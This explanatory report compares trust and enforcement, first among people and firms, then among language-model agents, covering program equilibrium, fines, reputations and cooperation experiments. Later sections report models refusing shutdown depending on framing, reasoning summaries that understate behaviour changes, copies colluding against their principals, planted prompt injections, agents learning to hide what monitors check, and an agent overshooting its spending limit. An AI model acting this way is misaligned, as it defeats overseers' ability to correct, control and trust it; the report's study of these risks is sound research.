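The conclusion in favour of weak courts depends on how many Bs are honest and whose gains are counted. If honesty disappears under middling courts, each task still produces 17 units on average, of which A gets 5. Under weak courts, A keeps every task that would have gone to a selfish B, and those tasks produce only 8 units each. Total output is therefore higher under weak courts only if more than three-quarters of Bs are honest, but A does better if more than one in six are. The people who hand out tasks might well prefer weak courts to middling ones even when society as a whole loses by them.

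The argument also depends heavily on A's ability to recognise an honest B. Bohnet and colleagues say that recognition needn't be perfect as long as A gets good enough signals. But if A can't tell at all, honest people earn no more than selfish people when courts are weak. A either keeps every task, and both types earn 4 units, or entrusts every task, and selfish people earn 14.4 on average while honest people earn 10. Weak enforcement seems best suited to small or well-informed groups, such as the ranchers of Shasta County, where A would know B's reputation anyway.

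### When enforcement makes trust more useful

In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) varied trust and enforcement separately, which surveys cannot do. In each of their markets, seven principals offered wages to ten agents over fifteen periods. Agents who accepted an offer were free to choose how much effort to put in. The experimenters influenced the principals' initial trust by showing them real choices from earlier sessions, in which agents had behaved either well or badly.

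There were three main settings. In the weakest, principals did not have to pay the wage they had promised, and nobody could recognise a past partner. In the middle one, the promised wage was binding. In the strongest, the promised wage was binding and principals could also keep track of how each agent had performed. (Keeping track of past performance counts as informal enforcement in the terms used here, so the experiment is about more than formal contracts.)

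High initial trust made no difference in the weakest setting. Principals promised high wages and then paid low ones, and agents soon stopped working hard. In the middle setting, trusting principals offered more and got more effort. But some agents took the high wage and did very little, so high offers were not profitable on average, and trusting principals slowly stopped making them. In the strongest setting, initial trust had a large effect that lasted until the final rounds. Trusting principals offered high wages, saw which agents responded, and kept making good offers to them. Distrustful principals had the same tools but offered low wages from the start, so they never found out which agents would have repaid a high one.

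In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, better enforcement helped trusting principals a great deal and distrustful ones only a little, so enforcement and trust were complements. This can't hold at every level of enforcement, because a perfectly enforced contract makes trust unnecessary. The experiment also included a fourth setting in which enforcement was strong enough to replace trust.

This is consistent with the claim that better courts can crowd out honesty, because the two kinds of enforcement have different effects. The middling court pays A back often enough that A no longer needs to know who is honest. A binding wage and a record of past performance help a principal find the honest agents and reward them. People have more reason to be good partners when a rule makes good partners easier to tell from bad ones, and less reason when it makes the difference irrelevant to A.

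### What surveys of firms can show

Among firms, contracts and trust tend to go together. In 2002 Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger published a study of companies that bought information services from outside suppliers. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes it as an in-depth survey of senior managers. Managers with more detailed contracts also tended to report more open and cooperative dealings. But the headline is too strong, because answers collected at one point in time can't show whether the contracts led to the trust.

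In 2015 Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau combined 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations. They found that contracts and trust were positively related, and that both were associated with greater satisfaction and less opportunism. In a sample this large, the link between contracts and trust is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still arise if contracts had no effect on trust.

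Trust can be more common in deals with detailed contracts even if contracts have no effect on trust, because both may depend on the size of the deal. Suppose that half of all deals are large and half are small. Firms take more care over large deals, so 80% of these have a detailed contract and 80% have a partner the firm trusts. In small deals, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that among deals of the same size, trusted partners are equally common with and without a detailed contract. A researcher who ignores size will find trusted partners in 68% of the deals with detailed contracts and in only 32% of the others.

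Researchers can adjust for the size of a deal, but not for everything that matters. Trust may also lead to better contracts. Partners who trust each other are more willing to share the information needed for a detailed contract, and those who have worked together for years have had more chances to add terms that address past problems. When one manager answers all the survey questions, being pleased with the deal may lead that manager to rate both the contract and the partner highly. Surveys also leave out deals that never happened because a contract was too weak or a partner too suspicious. Adding more studies with the same weaknesses gives a more precise estimate of the correlation but doesn't make its cause any more certain.

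Even so, the correlation is some evidence against the view that contracts usually destroy trust between firms. If they did, something else would have to make contracts and trust occur together strongly enough to hide the damage. Better evidence could come from following the same pairs of firms before and after a change in the law that made contracts easier or harder to enforce.

### What separates helpful rules from harmful ones

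The laboratory studies and the surveys conflict less than they seem to, partly because they study different rules. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, the minimum applied only to the agent and gave the agent no new information about the job. Firms normally negotiate contracts that bind both sides, and much of a contract covers delivery dates, specifications and whom to call when something breaks. A delivery date is unlikely to insult a supplier, but a clause that lets the customer search the supplier's offices without notice could.

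It seems to help if a rule applies to everyone, because then it isn't a judgment of anyone in particular. In one set of experiments, where the same enforceable limits bound both parties, a handshake agreement alone did strictly better than a handshake plus an enforceable minimum in only one of four games. The agents who accepted the experimenters' minimum more readily than a principal's also fit this pattern, as do the parents of Asnières, who had a say in their own fine. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* lists half a dozen studies in which devices for enforcing cooperation backfired, so the danger is real, but that doesn't mean every rule will backfire.

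The size of a penalty also matters, though it is harder to give advice about. A fine too small to deter anyone can still cause offence or suggest a price, so a group that fines people should probably set fines large enough to deter them, or not use fines at all. Penalties in Ostrom's lasting communities started small, but they came from neighbours who had helped to make the rule, and people knew that larger ones could follow. The parents in Haifa could assume that their small fine was the most that would ever happen.

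Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. One of its largest donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid a fraud for which he later went to prison. Some members then wanted the movement to have more formal governance. *Keep EA high trust*, a post on the movement's online forum, argued for continuing to rely on trust instead.

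A community that lends, hires and shares information because its members have a common purpose saves a great deal of time, and members who have to prove their honesty at every turn may well resent it. But a common purpose is easy to fake, and a group known to trust its members will attract people who want to take advantage. Rules about how much a charity may depend on one donor, or about who sits on whose board, would have been more useful than closer checks on volunteers' expenses, because the fraud took place inside a company that the movement did not run. Such rules would also place almost no burden on ordinary members.

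The timing of such rules may matter as much as their content. A charity's director has no reason to take offence at a long-standing requirement for two signatures on large payments. But if the board introduces that requirement a week after a rumour about the director, the director will find it hard not to see it as an accusation.

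## Whether trust and sanctions mean the same between AI systems

It is far from obvious that a program can take offence at a new rule the way a charity's director can. Suppose now that A and B are language-model agents, with A working for a publisher that needs a report and B for a research firm. The payoffs are the same as before, except that they go to the companies.

One could argue that one AI system cannot trust another at all, or that it doesn't need to because it can inspect the other system. If trust fails, one might still expect rules and fines to work on an AI system as they would on a person.

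### Whether an agent can betray anyone

The argument that A can only rely on B, as people rely on a bridge, runs as follows:

1. To trust B is to expect good conduct from B's character or regard for others, so that a failure by B would be a betrayal and not just a breakdown.
2. B is a program that produces text. It has no character and no regard for anyone.
3. So A can rely on B but cannot trust it.

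Some definitions of trust don't depend on the other party's motives. On Gambetta's account, A trusts B when A's estimate of the chance that B will do the job is high enough, and a program can easily hold such an estimate and act on it. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) summarises Castelfranchi and Falcone's slightly more demanding theory, in which A has a goal and believes that B is both able and willing to do what will achieve it. If "willing" means only that B will do the job when it can, a program can trust B in this sense too.

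But a definition this minimal does not distinguish an agent that does good work unprompted from one that does it only when inspected. So it matters whether an AI agent can have anything that functions like character.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests some of them can, up to a point. The experiment put three recent models in an invented world where each instance (a running copy of a model, with its own context) earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep, and shut down for good if its balance fell below zero. The models chose how to divide credits, or the tasks they tended to prefer, between themselves and another model. Sometimes the other model would not learn of the choice, and sometimes future partners would see it.

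OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more away when their choices were public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly every partner as highly as its own, and making its choices public made little difference. If people behaved this way, we would attribute Fable's pattern to good character and part of the other two models' pattern to concern for reputation. A would have a reason to prefer Fable for a job whose result nobody else would hear about.

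Perrault and Wilder say that current models do not have very "sticky" dispositions of this kind, and that a change of framing can alter their behaviour dramatically. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives a similar warning about cooperation in simple games, and proposes testing narrower properties instead, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment when doing so leaves it worse off, and whether it follows norms only to avoid the consequences of breaking them. Researchers can study both without settling whether the agent has feelings.

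It is harder to see how B could wrong A. A has no money to lose and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings to hurt. When B skimps, the publisher suffers, and the blame falls on the research firm or on the developer who made promises about the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents as "negotiating" and "colluding" but adds that these words are not meant to imply human-like intent or moral agency. The companies can still betray each other through their agents.

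The argument therefore succeeds if trust requires someone who could be blamed. If trust requires only that A expect B to behave well because of B's settled disposition rather than incentives, A could trust B as long as that disposition is settled enough, which is often doubtful with present models.

A also has to be good at judging whom to trust. Debnath and colleagues gave GPT-4o and three other older models a definition of trust and five conversations between an invented professor and a prospective PhD student. After each conversation, the model assessed how much the two trusted each other. GPT-4o sensibly reported growing trust when the student came back with better ideas, and strained trust when he missed a second deadline without asking for help. But it also credited the professor with advice he had not given.

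AI agents can describe trust between two people more easily than they can spot a cheat. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The agents playing the deceivers won 70% of the games, whereas each side wins roughly half the time when competent people play. They also cite a study of group debates between agents, in which adding one persuasive adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

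### Programs that read each other

If A is a poor judge of character, perhaps it can do without judging. A person can't open up a business partner and look inside, but B is software:

1. A can inspect whatever determines B's conduct.
2. From this, A can work out what B will do with the task.
3. If A knows what B will do, A does not need to trust B.

Game theorists have worked out what would follow if the first two premises were true. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium for games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text and then chooses an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

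The simplest example is a program that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3.

1. If both players hand in CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.
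2. If one player hands in anything else, the other's CliqueBot sees a mismatch and defects.
3. The player who switched now gets 1 at most, so switching does not pay.

Two strangers can therefore cooperate in a game they play only once, without fines, reputations or a good opinion of each other. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. CliqueBot doesn't need access to its own text because, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains, programmers can write a program that reproduces its own text. McAfee and Rubinstein had discussed this idea in the same setting in 1984 and 1998.

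The same device solves the problem of A's task, because A can read B's program and so can believe it, unlike a bare promise. The publisher submits a program that entrusts the task only if B's program matches, word for word, one that does the job properly. The research firm then gets 10 by submitting the matching program and 4 by submitting any other.

CliqueBot is fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes it in C++ and the other in Python, the two versions defect against each other. Companies would have to agree on the program's exact text beforehand.

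A sturdier program, often called FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) took this approach to program equilibrium using provability logic, the study of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement.

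If the statement that both FairBots cooperate has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself, and both cooperate. The 2016 paper extended the result to programs with limited computing power, which need not be copies of each other.

A program can also simulate its opponent. Suppose it cooperates outright 5% of the time, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs play, each run starts another until one cooperates outright, which takes 20 runs on average. The earlier runs copy that choice, so both programs cooperate. A player who submits a program that always defects averages 1.1 against this one, instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation. But with three players, each run simulates two others 95% of the time, so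 it starts 1.9 new runs on average and the number of runs grows exponentially.

Language models can take part in games like these by writing the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submitted short Python strategies that could read the opponent's code and adapt to it. The study also tested how well models could predict cooperative behaviour from the code of more than 230 strategies written by people, and concluded that models can understand such code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of an opponent's program. This avoids the need for formal proofs, but a model can misread the code.

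### Why language models do not meet the conditions

In these games, the players exchange short programs, not the models that write them. This is useful if the program will make the decision, as it might in an auction. It doesn't help the publisher much, because no short program can write a good report and B has to do that itself.

CliqueBot's text determines what it will do, but a language model's behavior depends on more than its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. It also depends on the model's instructions, the documents it reads, the conversation so far and usually some randomness in word choice. Nobody can read the weights well enough to predict what the model will do. A version of CliqueBot that compared only weights would approve a partner that had matching weights but had been told to skimp.

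Small differences in context can matter a great deal. Perrault and Wilder gave GPT-5.6 Sol two descriptions of the other model that differed only in whether they called it a "continuation" or a "fork". Both said that it duplicated GPT-5.6 Sol's entire context up to that point. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if a continuation would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if a fork would.

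The research firm could disclose B's instructions as well as its weights, but it may regard both as trade secrets, and many firms rent models whose weights they have never seen. Disclosure also wouldn't cover what B reads later. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for visiting agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Such an instruction could change B's behavior after A has inspected it.

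A could give B trial jobs instead. One success would show that B can do a task, but Reid and colleagues point out that no number of tests can show that an agent can't do something, particularly if it has a reason to hide the ability. Reading B's stated reasoning is also an imperfect check. In several settings, Perrault and Wilder found that summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning understated changes in its behaviour or left them out almost entirely.

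Agents can prove some narrower claims. For example, B's firm could use cryptography to prove that it has enough money to pay a fine without revealing its balance. Such proofs reduce what A has to take on trust, but they do not show that B will check its facts. When companies do exchange readable programs, they depend on the platform's operator to make sure that each company runs the program it handed in.

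### What a fine means to an agent that owns nothing

Suppose that the companies turn to governance. The case for using the rules they already have is simple:

1. Governance works by making some acts impossible and attaching penalties to others.
2. AI agents run into barriers, and respond to penalties, as people do.
3. So governance carries over to them unchanged.

Barriers work well on AI agents as well as on people. The checking program in Ghoroghi's office building stops a command from reaching the cooling plant whether a person or an agent sent it. An agent can also respond to a penalty. If B's instructions are to maximise the firm's profit, and they mention a fine of 7 units that is certain to be imposed, B has a reason to do the job properly. Enforced rules also reduced severe collusion in the simulated markets of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

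But in such cases the fine matters to B only because someone told B to care about the firm's money. Reid and colleagues write that "an AI is not sanctionable". Perrault and Wilder note that researchers can't pay a model as they would a human volunteer, and that it isn't clear a model would want money if it had a bank account. Exclusion may not deter a model either. In a fictional world, Claude Fable 5.1 let itself shut down to keep most of its partners running. A model might act differently in a real one, but a diamond dealer facing expulsion from the New York club would be unlikely to volunteer to leave.

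But the principal has money to lose. If the research firm told B to skimp, the firm is in the same position as the original B. An inspector who catches half of all betrayals deters the firm with any fine above 12 units.

Now suppose that the firm gave no such order, but B skimps on one job in five because it misreads its instructions. The firm could stop this by checking every report before delivery, at a cost of 1 unit each. Every skimped job brings the firm 6 extra units and an average fine of half of *F*, where *F* is the fine. So the firm checks the reports when

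0.2 × (0.5*F* − 6) > 1, that is, *F* > 22.

A fine of 15 would stop the firm from cheating on purpose but would not give it enough reason to supervise an agent that cheats by accident. Penalties for what agents do may therefore have to be higher than penalties for what people order them to do. Higher fines would also fall on careful firms whose agents still make mistakes, which is a good reason to allow appeals.

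A fine on an agent's principal does nothing if the principal has no assets, or if the agent has no principal. Reid and colleagues mention agents set up to act on their own behalf and agents that outlive the person they worked for, but leave the question of legal personhood for such agents to lawyers. Until someone answers it, switching off an agent without a principal would protect its next client but would not compensate anyone for the harm already done.

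### Copies, new names and erased memory

We can usually assume that a person has one body, one history and a name that is hard to change, but none of this holds for the AI system B.

Copying can make it easier for A to trust agents, because A does not have to get to know each one separately. If B's firm runs 100 copies of one model with the same instructions, A can learn a lot about all of them by testing one. However, each copy may encounter different documents and different incentives to misbehave in its work.

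Copies also tend to fail together. Suppose the publisher assigns 100 reports to 100 agents, one each, and each agent has a 10% chance of skimping. If the agents fail independently, about 10 reports will be bad, and there will almost never be more than 20. If they all share a flaw that has a 10% chance of appearing, all 100 reports will be bad when it appears and none will be otherwise. The average number of bad reports is the same in both cases, but a publisher that could survive 20 bad reports might not survive 100.

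Inspectors have the same weakness. If one inspector catches 80% of bad work, adding a second who makes independent mistakes raises the figure to 96%, but adding a copy that misses exactly the same things leaves it at 80%. Reid and colleagues list shared models as a risk even within one organisation, since agents that share blind spots are worse at correcting each other. An inspector built on the same model as B could also be too lenient, because language models tend to favour their own output.

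Close similarity may also lead agents to cooperate against their principals' wishes. In a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success to help their group. Perrault and Wilder say that this could come from concern for the group, from goals that the copies shared, or from how easily copies can predict each other. Agents that care about the group should keep helping copies even when their goals conflict, whereas agents that help only because they share a goal should stop.

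As on the review website, an agent can drop a bad reputation by taking a new name. It can also fake a good one through a Sybil attack, in which it registers many identities and has them vouch for one another. If identities 1, 2 and 3 all report excellent dealings with identity 4, identity 4 looks trustworthy to a newcomer. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or about 88 agents per person.

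Charging for new identities would help. Suppose that every betrayal becomes known, but B can come back under a new name. B gains 6 units by betraying a client, so a registration charge of more than 6 makes betrayal unprofitable. An honest newcomer gains 6 units more from each job than from other work, so it needs a second job to earn back the charge. If only half of all betrayals become known, the charge has to exceed 12.

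If B's memory is erased between jobs, a rule can still deter it as long as the rule is in its current instructions, but B can't learn from earlier fines. Only the firm that runs B would then learn from small first penalties like those in Ostrom's communities. Similarly, if A forgets a betrayal between jobs, its threat to give B no more work is empty unless somebody keeps a record for it.

### What a reputation attaches to

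A record of "B's" past conduct could be about the model, the instance or the operator, meaning the firm that runs it.

| Whose record | What it tells A | How it can mislead | Who loses from a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | How the model has behaved for many users | Other users gave it different instructions | The developer, through lost sales |
| The instance | How this running copy has behaved so far | A new document or instruction may change its conduct | Nobody, once the instance ends |
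| The operator | How well the firm sets up and supervises its agents | The firm may have changed its model since | The firm |

The operator is usually the best party to sanction, because it lasts from job to job and has something to lose. But its record can quickly become a poor guide to its next job. A research firm whose agent did 47 of its last 50 jobs properly may have installed a different model this morning. Rules can go out of date in the same way as reviews from clients. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) note in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that AI systems can change in days, while organisations, laws and customs take weeks to years to adjust.

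A useful record would probably include the operator's name and the model and permissions in use at the time. Clients could then hold the operator responsible for all the results but give less weight to those from before the last change. Even this record might overstate how much A knows about B, since a small edit to B's instructions can matter more than a new model.

It is also unclear whose future an agent protects when it looks after its reputation. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave away more when later partners would see their choices, but an agent may not value what happens to its continuations. The operator can avoid the question by telling the agent to protect the firm's reputation.

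### Whether rules crowd out good conduct in machines

People behave worse under some rules because they resent them. There is little reason to assume B resents an inspector, although a model trained on human writing might imitate someone who does.

B seems more likely to treat the rule as information, as the parents in Haifa may have treated their fine. Language models draw inferences from their instructions all the time. If the instructions mention a fine of 2 units for unchecked facts, B may conclude that skipping the checks is acceptable when it saves more than 2 units.

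Perrault and Wilder's experiment offers some indirect evidence. In one version, they told the models that this was an evaluation, that it would run many times, and that success would be measured by the average number of credits a model obtained. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative. Claude Fable 5.1 began to value credits for its own copies above credits for other models. The explicit score seems to have displaced some of the consideration the models showed without it, much as a bonus for extra pages can displace fact-checking.

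But the models also learned from the score what the experimenters wanted, so they may simply have been following instructions. Making choices public did not have this effect alone; two of the models became more generous and the third hardly changed. The experiment included no fines and no inspector sent by a distrustful partner, so it does not test crowding out directly.

A direct test could repeat the Haifa study with agents in place of parents. Unlike the parents, an agent whose memory has been erased should go back to its old behaviour as soon as its instructions no longer mention the fine, unless developers have trained it further on its experience under the fine.

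A more serious version of the problem could arise if developers reward agents during training for passing a monitor's checks, because the agents may learn to hide what the monitor looks for. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the monitor's scores out of training.

### One organisation, a federation and an open environment

How much of this matters depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two agents in each setting share. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to A's task.

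| Setting | Who makes the rules | Basis of trust, in the report's terms | If B skimps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation that runs both agents | Provenance: it knows where every agent came from | It corrects B, restricts it or switches it off |
| Federation | The member organisations by agreement, or a platform | Mediation: the shared framework binds every member | The publisher uses the agreed dispute process against B's firm |
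| Open environment | Nobody, apart from voluntary standards | Verification, or none | Often nothing, and B may return under another name |

Reid and colleagues use "trust" more broadly than this report does. Under the definition adopted earlier, knowing where an agent came from is mostly a basis for reliance, and a binding agreement provides assurance.

Within one organisation, a fine would only move money between the organisation's own accounts. The main danger is misunderstanding, which neither goodwill nor fines would prevent. Reid and colleagues imagine a company chatbot that asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney without saying where the traveller is leaving from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A booking form with a required field for the departure airport would have prevented this.

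In a federation, misunderstandings can become disputes. In another invented case, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The companies need to agree on what the fields in a shared form mean, as well as on the form itself.

They also need to agree on authority. Suppose a buyer lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then halves the limit during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer can't undo this alone, because the seller may already have acted on the order. Reid and colleagues suggest the agent should confirm the terms before closing, and the marketplace should allow a cooling-off period. Fines and exclusion are most useful in a federation, because each agent has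 a known owner that has signed an agreement and has something to lose.

In an open environment, A may not know who owns B, or even whether B is an agent. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown counterparty as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems at first. An organisation can then limit its agent to a few harmless actions, or let it do more but only with partners that follow shared standards for identity and conduct. Some of what this requires already exists, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets merchants and banks see that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder.

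An organisation can be wrong about which setting it is in. A shop that built its service agent to talk to human customers may think it controls every agent involved, until a customer sends their own. The shop can ask visiting agents to identify themselves, but it can't make them, and no widely trusted body yet issues identities it could check.

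## Which mechanisms make groups of language-model agents cooperate

A platform operator usually can't choose the instructions of the agents that visit, but it can set the terms on which they deal with one another. It might publish the agents' records, enforce their contracts or let the same agents meet repeatedly. Tewolde and colleagues compared four such arrangements, which they call cooperation mechanisms, using the same games and models for each. Earlier experiments with AI agents had tested one mechanism at a time in one or two games, so it was hard to tell which worked better.

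### Four games and four ways to change them

Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game described earlier. The third was the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Two sellers who both name 5 get 5 each, but either could get 6 by naming 4 instead. Undercutting by 1 is also profitable when both name 4 or both name 3, so sellers who think it through both name 2.

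The fourth was a trust game much like A's task. Both players get 10 if A entrusts the money to B and B shares the proceeds. If B keeps everything, B gets 20 and A gets nothing. If neither cooperates, they get 4 each. B has to choose without seeing what A did, and gains 10 instead of 6 by betraying A.

The players were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small Qwen3 model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned step by step before answering. All date from 2025 or earlier. Each model had instructions to maximise its own total points. Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts left out the games' names and labelled the actions A0 and A1, but Gemini still recognised at least one game, calling it "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" in a sample of its reasoning.

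Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of playing another round after each one, and they saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. In the trust game, B would gain 10 by betraying but could lose 6 in each later round. B can expect four more rounds on average, so a selfish B has good reason to share.

Under the reputation mechanism, players met a new partner at random each round. In one version, they saw the partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners and of those partners' partners.

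A mediator is a program that follows a public plan to play on behalf of anyone who delegates their decision to it. In the example of A's task, if both players delegate, the mediator might entrust the task to B on A's behalf and do it properly on B's behalf. If only A delegates, it might keep the task. So if A delegates, B gets 10 by delegating too and 4 by refusing. This has much the same effect as CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with its own copies, but nobody has to read anyone's code.

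A contract adds payments that depend on what the players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players could agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. A player facing a cooperator would then get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting (3 minus the payment). A player facing a defector would also get 2 by cooperating, all of it from the defector's payment, and 1 by defecting. So cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

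The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the proposal with the most votes was adopted. A contract took effect only if every player signed it, and players could always decline to delegate to the mediator.

### What each mechanism achieved

The table puts average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates fully.

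| Game | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation (partner's record) | Reputation (fuller record) | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

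Contracts did best on average and mediators came second, but most of the contracts' lead over mediators came from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two scored nearly the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. In the trust game, which is the closest to A's task, simple repetition did better than both.

Contracts also divided the gains unevenly, so a contract that raised the total could still be a bad deal for a player who signed it. The two versions of Gemini averaged 1.14 and 1.06 under contracts, more than an equal share under full cooperation, which was possible because contracts can move points from one player to another. Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. In the public goods game, Claude's average was lower than it would have been if everyone had defected, though it varied a great deal between runs.

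The ranking of the mechanisms changes again when nobody is tempted to defect. As a check, Tewolde and colleagues ran a stag hunt in which the best outcome was 5 points each. The average was 3.7 with no mechanism, 4.3 with contracts and almost 5 with the simpler form of reputation. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to hunt the stag. Contracts seem to have confused the weaker models in a game where players only needed to expect each other to hunt the stag.

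### What happens when successful models spread

The averages above assume that all six models are equally common, but users may switch from models that earn little to those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with a standard method from evolutionary game theory, in which each model's share of the population grows if it scores above average and shrinks if it scores below. They ran the simulation for 1,000 steps and measured payoffs in the resulting population.

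| Mechanism | Equal shares of each model | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The pressure to do well favoured cooperation only when there was a mechanism. Without one, that pressure eliminated what little cooperation there was. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, lost points to the other models and died out.

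For example, suppose half of a population always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, and the other half are reciprocators, who cooperate until their partner defects and then defect for good. In a single round, reciprocators average 1 point and defectors 2, so defectors spread. But suppose each pair plays five rounds on average. Against a reciprocator, a defector then gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of 1.4 per round.

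| Average points per round | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector | In a half-and-half population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Defector | 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 |

With repetition, the reciprocators spread because they do so well with each other. But even then, if fewer than a quarter of the population were reciprocators, they would seldom meet, defectors would score more, and cooperation would die out. The result of 0.99 therefore depends partly on which six models Tewolde and colleagues started with. The models also never changed. In a real market, developers would be training new ones, and some might learn to exploit the cooperators.

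There is no corresponding figure for reputation because the simulation requires a fixed score for each model against every other model. Under reputation, an agent's payoff from one meeting depends on what it and its partner did earlier with other agents, so a pairing such as Claude against Gemini has no fixed score.

### Why theory did not predict the ranking

Tewolde and colleagues also proved a theorem about all four mechanisms. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, as everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, then under each mechanism the players can reach that outcome in an equilibrium. For repetition and the fuller form of reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough.

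In the proof, everyone follows the agreed plan under the threat that if anyone departs from it, the others will go back to defecting. The theorem does not guarantee that players will find this equilibrium. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as long as everyone refuses to sign the contract or use the mediator. The theorem is therefore consistent with all four mechanisms scoring 1 or all four scoring 0.

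The models cooperated less when they could see the records of a partner's past partners as well as the partner's own, although in theory this extra information should, if anything, help. For example, if B's record shows that B defected against C, B may be a cheat or may have been punishing C for cheating someone else, and only C's record can show which.

The agents also scored lower when further rounds were more likely, although a selfish player should care more about its reputation when it expects to play for longer. Under the simpler form of reputation, their average in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 points when the chance of another round was 70% to 1.41 at 80% and 1.32 at 90%.

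Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator leaves the agent little to decide except whether to delegate. Under reputation, the agent has to read a list of past games, guess what they reveal about its partner, and work out how future partners will judge its own choice.

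The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In the reputation games, 58% of it mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, so there seems to have been little reason to earn a good reputation.

But the way Tewolde and colleagues set up the mechanisms may also have favoured contracts and mediators. Because the models voted on proposals, one competent model could write a good contract for the whole group. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The models had no similar chance to agree on how to interpret a bad record, for example by voting on a rule that punishing a cheat does not count against a player. Tewolde and colleagues accept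 that other versions of the same mechanisms could rank differently.

It is also unclear whether people would do any better with reputation. Tewolde and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001), in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. But that experiment tested whether people who have received help pass it on to someone else, not whether they help strangers with good records, so it provides little evidence of how people would have behaved in these games.

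### Whether governance beat trust

Contracts and mediators, which are forms of governance, scored higher on average than repetition and reputation, but this does not show that governance works better than trust.

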